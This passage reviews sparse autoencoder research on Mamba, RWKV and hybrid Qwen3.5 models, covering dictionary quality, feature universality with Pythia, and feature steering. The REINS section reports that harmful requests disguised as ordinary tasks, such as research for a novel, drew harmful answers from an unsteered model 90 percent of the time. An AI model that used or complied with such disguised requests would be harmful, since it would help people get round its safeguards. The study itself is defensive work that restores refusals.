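Wang and colleagues report no L0, reconstruction error or loss for their Mamba, RWKV or Pythia dictionaries. They must have had the sparsity figures, because one of their baselines is a random dictionary with the same sparsity as the Mamba one. They comment on quality only for the transformer, suggesting that the residual stream in Pythia's final layer may be unusual enough to have made the dictionary there worse.

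They already trained dictionaries with three values of λ, so measuring L0 and loss recovered for these would give a rough sweep, with three points on a curve for each model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the Mamba dictionaries are reasonable. Many of their features closely match features in Pythia, which would be surprising if training had failed. GPT-4o also gave sensible labels to some of them. It described one feature in layer 12 as the phrase "more or less", though its label for another, in layer 19, was a vague mixture of long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate different degrees of matching, so the examples don't indicate how many features are clear. They also retrained their Pythia dictionaries from a different random start to see how reproducible the features were, but they didn't repeat this check on Mamba.

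*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* also gives no L0 or loss for its Mamba dictionary, and neither do the smaller public projects. joelburget's *mamba-sae* (2023) contains a script for finding good training settings, but no results. amantimalsina's *mamba-sae* offers the weights of an autoencoder for Mamba-130m without any measurements. The most important test would be to insert the reconstructions into the model and measure how its predictions change, but this is still on the to-do list in FAR AI's library.

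*recurrentlens* is a software package for training SAEs on Mamba and Mamba-2. Its developer planned to release three TopK dictionaries for Mamba-130m with version 0.1.1, along with the missing figures for L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered. The dictionaries were to cover layers 2, 6 and 10, with 16,384 features each. In June 2026 version 0.1.1 was available for download, but the project page still listed all three dictionaries as planned. The page listed RWKV-7 as a target for a later version.

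Even when those figures are available, they won't be directly comparable with most transformer results. By default, the package trains on the vector that leaves a block's output projection. This vector is only what one block adds to the residual stream, although the documentation calls it the equivalent of the residual stream. The default run also uses 200,000 tokens, as a quick check that the code works, whereas the developer intends to use at least 100 million for the planned dictionaries.

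For comparison, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives results for each layer of a transformer about the size of Mamba-130m, with the same residual stream width of 768. At layer 7, the dictionary explains 93.1 percent of the variance with an L0 of 57, and the model's loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45 when it runs on the reconstructions. At layer 11, the dictionary explains 93.3 percent with an L0 of 59, but the loss rises to 3.57. Two dictionaries with nearly the same L0 and reconstruction error can therefore differ considerably in how much they harm the model's predictions, so reconstruction error alone would be weak evidence of how good a Mamba dictionary is.

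Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. Training a GPT-2 dictionary with about 25,000 features on 300 million tokens took three hours. Comparing one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one of Pythia-160m, using three random seeds at each of five L0 values, would require 30 dictionaries, or about 90 hours of computation at the same speed.

### Benchmarks and interpretability scores

A matched sweep would show how accurately the dictionaries preserve activations and predictions, but not whether the features mean anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this difference using synthetic activations whose true features are known. One SAE design, which picks its active features one at a time, reconstructed activations better by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. They also found that L0 controls a trade-off between precision (how often an active feature is really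 present) and recall (how many of the features present the dictionary detects), which is another reason to compare Mamba and Pythia dictionaries at several values of L0.

For real language models, the standard set of tests is *SAEBench* (2025). It includes L0, loss recovered, and automated interpretability scoring. It also tests whether single features correspond to known concepts, and whether a researcher can use features to remove a piece of knowledge or a false association from the model. Another test measures feature absorption, a common failure in which a general feature stays inactive on certain words because a more specific feature activates on them instead.

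Sparse probing, one of the tests in the suite, trains a simple classifier to recognise something about a text, such as its language or a person's profession, from only a few of the dictionary's features. If the classifier does well with so few, the dictionary probably has features that correspond to that concept (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026, an audit of the suite).

No one appears to have published SAEBench results for a recurrent model. Such a run should be possible, since most of the tests need only a model, a place to read activations and a dictionary, and public baselines already exist for Pythia-160m. Comparing architectures would require an extra control, because if Mamba represents professions less clearly than Pythia does, a classifier will do worse on Mamba's features however good the dictionary is. Training a second classifier on each model's full residual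 stream would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

Automated interpretability scores for Mamba are also missing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the ten text samples on which a feature was most active, then rate the feature's complexity and the samples' consistency. But they use the ratings to explain why some Pythia features have a closer match than others, and don't report an average for either model.

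GPT-4o's ratings were also a weak substitute for human judgement. For the features that experts scored too, its ratings accounted for 29 percent of the variation in the experts' complexity scores (64 features) and 17 percent of the variation in their consistency scores (32 features). With so much disagreement, comparing average scores would require a large sample of features from each model, and preferably a check that GPT-4o isn't biased towards the kinds of features that one model has.

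### A different kind of autoencoder

Sunku Mohan and colleagues publish figures for an SAE on Mamba-130m, but it is the compressing autoencoder from the previous section, which reduces each activation from 768 numbers to 230. They trained it on Wikipedia text, and a second step describes the 230 numbers as sparse combinations of 512 components.

An ordinary dictionary can separate features in superposition because it has more features than the activation has dimensions. The autoencoder of Sunku Mohan and colleagues has only 512 components for 768 dimensions, and it first compresses each activation to 230 numbers. If two features of the original activation produce the same 230 numbers, no later step can separate them, however many components it uses. The researchers wanted a compact summary of the main variation in the activations, and they call the autoencoder a low-rank projection.

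The second step had a reported sparsity of 98.12 percent. If this is the share of the 512 components that are inactive on a typical token, about 10 are active. That is the closest thing to a published L0 for Mamba, but it counts the components of a compressed summary, so it can't be compared with the L0 of 57 for GPT-2.

The reconstruction error is 9,404.5, but this depends on the size of the activations, and without their variance we can't convert it into a fraction of variance unexplained. When the researchers amplified selected activations, the error fell to 238.2 and the sparsity to 62.05 percent. They take this as a sign that the modified model spreads information over more of its components. The table also lists a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 36.77 for unmodified Mamba, but not the perplexity when reconstructions replace the activations, so we can't calculate the loss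 recovered either.

The autoencoder did reveal some things about Mamba. Its features correlated strongly with the overall strength of the activation (0.87) and moderately with the token's position in the text (0.65). The position information was found at entries 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. These must be entries of the original activation, because neither the 230 numbers nor the 512 components go up to 640.

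They also tested groups of activation entries by copying their values from one input into another and measuring the change in the model's output. Groups found with the autoencoder had a larger effect (0.65 on their scale) than groups found with linear probes (0.48), which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. So the autoencoder does pick out parts of the activation that influence Mamba's behaviour. They compared Mamba with GPT-2 in several other tests, but published these autoencoder statistics only for Mamba and their modified versions of it.

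## What do dictionaries trained on hybrid models show?

Hybrid models have far more published dictionaries than Mamba or RWKV, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen team trained dictionaries for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The paper describes it as an ordinary SAE suite and doesn't discuss the mostly recurrent architecture of the four Qwen3.5 models.

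### The layers of Qwen3.5

According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repeats a four-layer block ten times, with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer in each block. Each of the 40 layers also contains a feed-forward part. This part is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 9 of 257 small networks and the model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.5-27B repeats the same block 16 times, with ordinary feed-forward parts. The older Qwen3 models use attention throughout. *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*, a Korean-language review of the Qwen3.5 architecture, confirms this from the code of the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.

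The hybrid model Qwen3.5 depends heavily on its recurrent layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training hybrid models, reports that removing the Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The model has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, so this doesn't show that a single recurrent layer matters more than a single attention layer.

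Each Gated DeltaNet layer in the 35B model has a state of 524,288 numbers, but Qwen-Scope's dictionaries take only the residual stream as input. *WriteSAE* describes dictionaries trained on the state itself, in the same model family.

### The design of Qwen-Scope

Deng and colleagues trained two groups of TopK dictionaries for each model. Each group has one dictionary for the residual stream after each layer, all trained at the same setting.

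| Model | Attention layers | Layers | Stream width | Features and k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | all | 28 | 2,048 | 32K, k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 36 | 4,096 | 64K, k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all | 48 | 2,048 | 32K with k = 50, 128K with k = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 in 4 | 24 | 2,048 | 32K, k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 in 4 | 32 | 4,096 | 64K, k = 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 in 4 | 64 | 5,120 | 80K, k = 50 or 100 |
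| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 in 4 | 40 | 2,048 | 32K with k = 50, 128K with k = 100 |

The four Qwen3.5 models have 160 layers and 320 dictionaries in total, and 240 of the dictionaries follow a Gated DeltaNet layer. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features, dates the release to May 2026 and hosts dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B.

The training data came from Qwen's in-house pretraining corpus, but the paper doesn't give the number of tokens. The researchers used the base version of each model except Qwen3.5-27B, for which they used the instruction-tuned version. They added a loss term for dead features like the one Gao and colleagues used, and discarded activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable.

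### What the Qwen team did with the dictionaries

The paper does not name a Qwen3.5 model in any of its applications, so the numbers below show what SAEs can do on Qwen3 and other transformers but provide little evidence about hybrids.

The steering examples are two case studies. In one, Qwen3 mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. In the other, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. They give no success rate for the change of style, but they tested the removal of Chinese on many responses. Subtracting the Chinese feature just before an unwanted switch consistently made switches rarer, and subtracting more of it reduced them further. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated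 language made almost no difference.

A second application is comparing benchmarks without running many models on them. For each question, Deng and colleagues recorded which features were active at the last token. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole benchmark activates, the rest are probably redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, a score based on this idea had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of redundancy, how well small random subsets preserved the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may explain some of the correlation, though the paper gives examples of small benchmarks that are more redundant than larger ones. The features also show which benchmarks overlap. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 percent of the features that the school-level GSM8K activates, while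 GSM8K activates only 10 percent of those for MATH. The paper doesn't name the model used for these results.

Deng and colleagues tested toxicity detection with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on text in 13 languages. They chose features that were active in many more toxic than clean examples, then classified a new text as toxic if any chosen feature was active anywhere in it. In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.90. The method kept about 99 percent of its performance when they chose features using only a tenth of the examples. Features chosen using English text transferred well to Russian and French but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The paper doesn't compare the method with a linear classifier trained on the raw activations, so it is unclear whether the dictionary improved accuracy or only made the decisions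 easier to trace.

The researchers noticed that the Chinese feature grows stronger over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. They therefore fine-tuned models with an extra loss term that penalises the feature when it rises above its usual level on text in other languages. After fine-tuning on 210,000 examples, 0.22 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses contained unwanted Chinese, compared with 0.81 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.53 percent with the best alternative method. For Qwen3-8B the share fell less, from 0.96 to 0.66 percent, and the alternatives reached 0.70 percent. Across five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, the method cut unwanted switching by more than half in most cases.

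Deng and colleagues also used features to find gaps in safety training data for Qwen3-8B. Replacing 4,000 random synthetic examples with 4,000 aimed at the missing features raised safety accuracy from 72.00 to 77.75 percent.

### Can Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 be compared?

The suite contains three closely matched pairs: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the two mixture-of-experts models. Within each pair, the residual streams have the same width, and the dictionaries have the same number of features and the same k. This meets several of the previous section's conditions for a fair comparison.

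The paper doesn't report reconstruction error, the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations, or interpretability scores for any of the dictionaries. On dead features, it reports only that almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number.

One difference the paper mentions between the models is that activations with extremely large norms appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Recurrence could explain why Qwen3.5 has fewer, but so could the gate that Qwen3.5 adds to its attention layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses attention throughout, but the paper doesn't single it out for having many of these activations.

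These outliers would complicate measuring the dictionaries. Suppose 999 ordinary activations each have a squared distance of 1 from the average, and one outlier has a squared distance of 10,000. If the dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each ordinary activation and 10 on the outlier, the fraction of variance unexplained is 209.8 / 10,999, or 1.9 percent, compared with 20 percent on the ordinary activations alone. A dictionary trained without outliers might instead reconstruct them very badly, and including them would then make it look much worse.

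*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) independently tests six Qwen-Scope dictionaries and excludes high-norm activations, but all six dictionaries are for Qwen3-8B, which is not a hybrid model. According to the paper, Qwen-Scope doesn't specify its threshold for discarding activations, so outside researchers can't reproduce the filter exactly.

Even with good measurements, a difference between the two series wouldn't isolate the effect of recurrence. The Qwen3.5 models are slightly larger and have fewer layers. Their training data also differs: they were trained on images as well as text and cover 201 languages and dialects. Their vocabulary is larger, so a token may cover more text on average, and 50 active features per token would mean fewer per word. The dictionaries may also have had different amounts of training. Mamba and Pythia are still the better pair for isolating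 the effect of architecture.

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction figures for dictionaries trained after every layer of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B to study refusals. The dictionaries have eight features per residual stream entry and use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, here 128, but lets individual tokens have more or fewer. Each was trained on 350 million tokens, mostly from the Pile, a general text collection, with some data about harmful requests.

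| Model | Features | Variance unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20,480 | 10.98% | 0.60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16,384 | 9.52% | 0.33% |

By these measures, a standard recipe works on the residual stream of a mostly recurrent model. The figures are averages over layers, and Ding and colleagues don't report how much the reconstructions raise the model's loss. The GPT-2 dictionary from the previous section left only 6.9 percent unexplained at layer 7, with fewer than half as many active features, but the models and training data differ too much to conclude that Qwen3.5 is harder to decompose.

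### Recurrent layers and attention layers

Comparing dictionaries within one hybrid model removes most of these confounds, because the layers share training data, vocabulary and residual stream width, and a recurrent layer always has an attention layer nearby.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, though, because the residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, so the two dictionaries have to reconstruct mostly the same thing. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, layer 22 (counting from 0) is recurrent and layer 23 is attention. The stream after layer 22 contains the output of 18 recurrent layers and 5 attention layers. Layer 23 adds the output of one more attention layer and one more feed-forward part.

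Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained dictionaries that can be used to compare recurrent and attention layers. They come in pairs, after layers 6 and 7, 14 and 15, 22 and 23, and 34 and 35. The first layer in each pair is recurrent and the second is attention. Both dictionaries in a pair have the same number of features, k and learning rate, and all were trained on 200 million tokens. A ninth dictionary, after layer 21, is a control. Layers 21 and 22 are both recurrent, so if the dictionaries after layers 22 and 23 differ no more than those after layers 21 and 22, layer type probably doesn't explain the difference.

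Yap published the dictionaries but no reconstruction errors or measures of feature similarity. The study reports which dictionary best separated prompts that called for more or less of a given trait. The best dictionary followed a recurrent layer for three of the five traits and an attention layer for the other two. Since five of the nine dictionaries follow recurrent layers, choosing at random would give about the same split.

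Ding and colleagues plot reconstruction error and dead features for every layer, but they call all the layers transformer layers and don't compare the two types. Their weights are public as *REINS-SAE*, so another researcher could make the comparison without training anything. The simplest method would compare the error after each attention layer with the average for the recurrent layers on either side, which would cancel any steady change with depth. Qwen-Scope's 27B dictionaries would allow 15 such comparisons at each k.

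A sharper test would use dictionaries trained on the layer outputs, before the feed-forward part, since these leave out what earlier layers contributed.

### Steering Qwen3.5

Yap mainly studied how to steer agents, meaning models that act through tools such as web search. For each of five traits, including autonomy and deference, Yap trained a linear probe on feature activations to distinguish prompts that called for more of the trait from prompts that called for less. Yap then multiplied the probe's weights by the decoder to get a single vector, which could be added to the residual stream at any strength.

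The test had 50 scenarios in which the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user a question. Adding the autonomy vector after layer 22 at a strength of 2 reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of 1.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). At a strength of 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario.

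Yap concluded that all five vectors mainly affect the same disposition, whether to act independently or defer to the user. The scoring weakens this conclusion because it counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if the model does nothing at all. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on this score, but Yap reports that they suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

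Yap's results also show that features can predict a trait without being what the model uses to produce it. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools came from the same dictionary and fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but the risk vector only suppressed activity. Yap didn't test a vector made by subtracting average activations, so the results don't show whether the dictionary improved the steering.

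In a result that may bear directly on recurrence, steering the model only while it processed the prompt increased other tool calls by 0.61 standard deviations, whereas steering only while it generated its answer had no detectable effect. Yap infers that the model selects its behavior while processing the prompt and carries that selection forward in its recurrent state.

The experiment can't establish the second part. A vector added after layer 22 changes the input to 12 later recurrent layers and 5 attention layers, which store keys and values for every prompt token. Either kind of memory could carry the decision, and a pure transformer might show the same pattern. Restoring the original keys and values after a steered prompt, while keeping the steered recurrent states, would help separate the two. Steering throughout also had a larger effect than steering the prompt alone (1.01 compared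 with 0.61), so steering during generation may add to the effect when combined with steering the prompt.

Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 towards refusing harmful requests. They built a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as research for a novel, and tested on a third of them. Their method lets the model begin an answer and uses gradients to find the features that most support it. It then restarts the answer with those features set to zero and, for the first eight tokens, adds features that are active when the model writes refusals. On the 4B model, the method zeroes 12 features and adds 2.

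| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Random features set to zero | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Best earlier SAE method | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% |

The random control shows that the choice of features matters, which is better evidence for the dictionary than reconstruction error. On the 2B model, the method cut harmful answers from 88.7 to 24.8 percent, but 12.8 percent of the output was broken. All the competing methods also used SAEs, so this study, like Yap's, does not show whether a simpler direction in the residual stream would have worked as well.

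The steering also changed 26.4 percent of the 4B model's answers to general multiple-choice questions and lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 50.0 to 45.4 percent. Ding and colleagues largely avoided these side effects by steering only when the features indicated that a prompt was harmful. The share of changed answers then fell to 0.1 percent, while the share of harmful answers stayed almost the same, at 26.7 percent.

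### Other hybrid models

A newer set of dictionaries, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers. Its developer trained each dictionary on 110 million tokens of code to select features for a small model that speeds up generation. An earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstructs the model's written reasoning better than the final one. More training on code apparently made the dictionaries worse on other text, so training text can also affect a comparison between architectures.

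All of these dictionaries are for models with the same three-to-one layout, but other hybrids would allow different tests. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), only about 8 percent of the layers are attention, and the rest alternate between Mamba-2 and feed-forward layers. A dictionary placed directly after one of these Mamba-2 layers would not include a feed-forward contribution from the same step, whereas the Qwen3.5 dictionaries do.

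Zamba reduces attention further. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes its single attention block, which the model reuses after roughly every six Mamba blocks with the same main weights each time. Dictionaries trained on that block's output at several depths could show whether the same attention weights produce the same features after different numbers of Mamba blocks.

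## Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Mamba and Pythia seem to learn mostly the same features. Wang and colleagues searched Mamba-130m for a counterpart to every feature in their Pythia-160m dictionaries. On average, the counterparts matched almost as closely as those from a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. The evidence comes mainly from one research group and one measure of similarity.

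### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the idea that similar features and circuits (groups of features connected by a network's weights) form across neural networks and tasks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it for image models in *Zoom In*, but called their evidence anecdotal. They found curve detectors in four image models with different architectures, and they didn't know whether such simple features were typical.

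If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers could catalogue features once and look them up in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study every important model separately. The answer also affects how much transformer research applies to Mamba and RWKV.

Wang and colleagues distinguish universality across training settings, model sizes, architectures, and languages or types of data. They mainly tested universality across architectures, and expected the features to be somewhere between identical and completely different.

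Pythia-160m and Mamba-130m share a tokenizer and training data (the Pile), and they are closer in size than their names suggest. Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting output tokens, which adds about 30 million parameters. Mamba has twice as many layers because each Mamba block combines the functions of an attention layer and an MLP.

### Matching features by their activations

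Wang and colleagues compared when features are active rather than the features' directions, because two models can represent the same feature in unrelated directions. They adapted a method that earlier researchers had used on neurons. The models must share a tokenizer, since both have to process the same tokens. For this reason, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only transformers with the same tokenizer.

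Wang and colleagues ran both models on 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, a general text collection, and recorded the activation of every feature on every token. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each Pythia feature and every feature in all 24 Mamba dictionaries, and kept the highest value. They call this the max pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC):

MPPC of Pythia feature i = max over j of E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

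Here v_i is the list of activations of Pythia feature i, v_j is the list for Mamba feature j, E is the average over tokens, and μ and σ are each list's mean and standard deviation. With 294,912 Pythia features and 589,824 Mamba features, there are about 174 billion pairs to compare.

Suppose that on six tokens a Pythia feature has the activations (0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0) and a Mamba feature has (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0). Both have a mean of 1, so their deviations from the mean are

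(−1, 3, −1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, −1, 3, −1)

The products of these deviations add up to 10, and the squares add up to 14 for each feature, so the correlation is 10/14, or 0.71. The two features are active on the same tokens but differ in which token activates them more strongly.

Now suppose another Mamba feature has the activations (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0). It misses one of the two tokens, but its correlation with the Pythia feature is still 0.88 because strong activations count for more than weak ones. If these were the only Mamba features, the Pythia feature's MPPC would be 0.88.

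Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't matter if one model's activations are larger overall. Several Pythia features can match the same Mamba feature. Lan and colleagues found such many-to-one matches between transformers, and their similarity scores rose slightly when they removed these matches. Wang and colleagues don't report how common these matches are between Pythia and Mamba.

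### The comparisons

An MPPC of 0.68 is hard to interpret on its own because the highest of hundreds of thousands of correlations will be above zero even if the two sets of features are unrelated. Wang and colleagues therefore also matched the Pythia features with a random dictionary that had as many features as the Mamba one and the same sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the average MPPC had less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.196.

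A score of 1 is also an unrealistic target, because training a dictionary twice on the same activations gives somewhat different features. A second set of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model measures this effect.

They also trained dictionaries on a second Pythia, which started from different random weights and saw its training data in a different order. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If so, the similarity between two models that differ only in seed is a rough upper limit on the similarity between models that differ in more ways. Mamba differs from the first Pythia in initial weights and data order, as the second Pythia does, and also in architecture.

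| Pythia features matched with | What differs | Average MPPC |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of dictionaries, same Pythia | Dictionary training | 0.806 |
| Another Pythia | Dictionary and model training | 0.725 |
| Mamba | Dictionary training, model training and architecture | 0.681 |
| Random dictionary | Features are random | Below about 0.2 |

More than 55 percent of the Pythia features have a correlation above 0.7 with a Mamba feature, and more than 25 percent have one above 0.95.

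In the earlier preprint, Wang and colleagues used text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the averages were higher: 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for the other Pythia and 0.81 for the second set of dictionaries, with more than 30 percent of features matched above 0.95. The published paper keeps these averages as a check on whether the result holds for other text.

The researchers also compared neurons, matching all of Pythia's MLP neurons with the activations that follow Mamba's SiLU functions. The average MPPC was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline, and fewer than 15 percent of the neurons scored above 0.4. The published scores are clearly above chance, although Wang and colleagues described the neurons in the preprint as showing almost no similarity.

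Neurons also match poorly between transformers, so the low neuron scores don't show that the two architectures work differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation with the other models' neurons exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons qualified, with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160m. SAE features are much better than neurons for comparing models, whether or not the architectures differ.

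### How much of the mismatch comes from the architecture?

The averages suggest a simple way to divide the mismatch. The drop from 1 to 0.806 must come from dictionary training, since nothing else differs. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. About 61 percent of the total drop of 0.319 would then come from dictionary training, 25 percent from the model's seed and 14 percent from the architecture. The OpenWebText averages give 73, 19 and 8 percent.

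Other work has also found that dictionary training is a large source of variation. In one case from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features.

This division is only a rough guide, because the effects may not be additive. If each change instead multiplied the average correlation by some factor, the factors would be 0.81, 0.90 and 0.94. Architecture would still have the smallest effect, but its share would be slightly different.

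The comparison also favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers as the other Pythia and so twice as many candidate features. Because matching takes the maximum over candidates, extra candidates can raise the score but not lower it. Matching against only 12 of Mamba's 24 dictionaries would be fairer and might show a gap larger than 0.044.

The gap also depends on a single pair of Pythia models. Without several seeds, we can't tell how much the average varies between training runs. Mamba and Pythia differ in depth and parameter count as well as in how they process earlier tokens, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

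Averages can also hide large changes in a few features. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each Pythia feature's score with the other Pythia from its score with Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60 percent of features, and 90 percent fell between −0.23 and 0.07. In the preprint, the range was −0.22 to 0.14.

So changing the architecture hardly affects most features' scores but greatly affects a minority. If the remaining 10 percent of features are split evenly between the two ends of the range, about 15,000 Pythia features score more than 0.23 lower when matched with Mamba than when matched with the other Pythia.

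The researchers interpret a near-zero difference as a sign that a feature is present in both architectures. But a feature that scores 0.15 with both models also has a difference of zero, so the 60 percent includes some features that have no good counterpart in either model.

### Does the result hold in other settings?

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other text, dictionaries and model sizes. The last column of the table is the difference between the other Pythia model's score and Mamba's.

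| Setting | Mamba | Other Pythia | Second dictionaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
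| TopK dictionaries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

Mamba always scores slightly lower than the other Pythia. The scores vary much more than the gap between them, so 0.681 should not be taken as a fixed measure of how similar the two architectures are.

TopK dictionaries score lower in every column, including the one where only the dictionary training differs. This agrees with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones.

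The largest models have the highest scores but also the widest gap. For them, changing the architecture lowers the score by 0.055, while switching from one Pythia to the other lowers it by 0.031. In the main experiment, changing the architecture lowers the score only about half as much as switching Pythias does. Architecture might matter relatively more in larger models, but this is only one comparison. The second transformer, Pythia-2.8B-v0, is also a different version of the model, so it may differ from the first in more than its seed.

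In the code result, the score for the second dictionaries is 0.806, exactly the same as in the main experiment, although the other two scores rose by about 0.06. This may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have reused the earlier figure.

### Matches occur at similar relative depths

The matching procedure can pair a Pythia feature with one in any Mamba layer, but the partner of a feature in layer l of Pythia was most likely to be around layer 2l of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. For example, the feature for the phrase "more or less" is in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. There are exceptions, such as a feature for kinds of written works in layer 7 of Pythia, whose partner is in layer 19 of Mamba.

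Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar pattern for neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models share a general structure, which stretches or compresses to fit the number of layers.

The depth pattern is evidence that the matches aren't mostly accidental, since accidental matches would be unlikely to line up by depth. It is weaker evidence of exactly where a feature forms, because the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer. A feature may therefore have almost equally good partners in several neighbouring layers, and MPPC records only the best one.

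Scores also fall with depth. Matches are closest for features in Pythia's first three layers and weakest for those in its last three. The researchers attribute this to later features being more complex.

### Matching in the other direction

MPPC is not symmetric, because a Pythia feature's best match in Mamba may itself match a different Pythia feature better. Wang and colleagues therefore also searched for each Mamba feature's best match in Pythia. The average MPPC rose from 0.68 to 0.74, even though each feature had half as many candidates.

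They attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which tend to have close matches. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, and its first seven mostly match Pythia's first three. If the layers scaled exactly in proportion, three Pythia layers would correspond to six Mamba layers.

For example, suppose simple features always score 0.9 and all others score 0.5. If 45 percent of Pythia's features are simple, its average is 0.68. If 60 percent of Mamba's are simple, its average is 0.74. Features of each type would match equally well in both directions, but the averages would differ because Mamba has a larger share of simple features.

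Between the two Pythia models, the averages in the two directions were 0.72 and 0.71. Mamba's features matched Pythia's better, with an average of 0.74, but this can't mean that Mamba is more like Pythia than a second Pythia is. Mamba's 0.74 should be compared with the average for two Mambas trained from different seeds, which the researchers don't report. Without that comparison, we know how much changing the architecture affects how well Pythia's features are matched, but not how much it affects Mamba's.

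### RWKV

Wang and colleagues also compared both models with RWKV-4 169M. Each row of the table shows where the features come from, and each column shows the model they searched for a match.

| Features from | Matched in Pythia | Matched in Mamba | Matched in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (another seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | not reported | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | not reported |

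In the preprint, Wang and colleagues described RWKV's results as slightly lower than Mamba's and suggested that dictionary training or some unknown factor might be responsible. They declined to conclude that Mamba is more similar to a transformer than RWKV is. In the published figures, RWKV's features score 0.25 lower in Pythia than Mamba's do, which is more than a slight difference.

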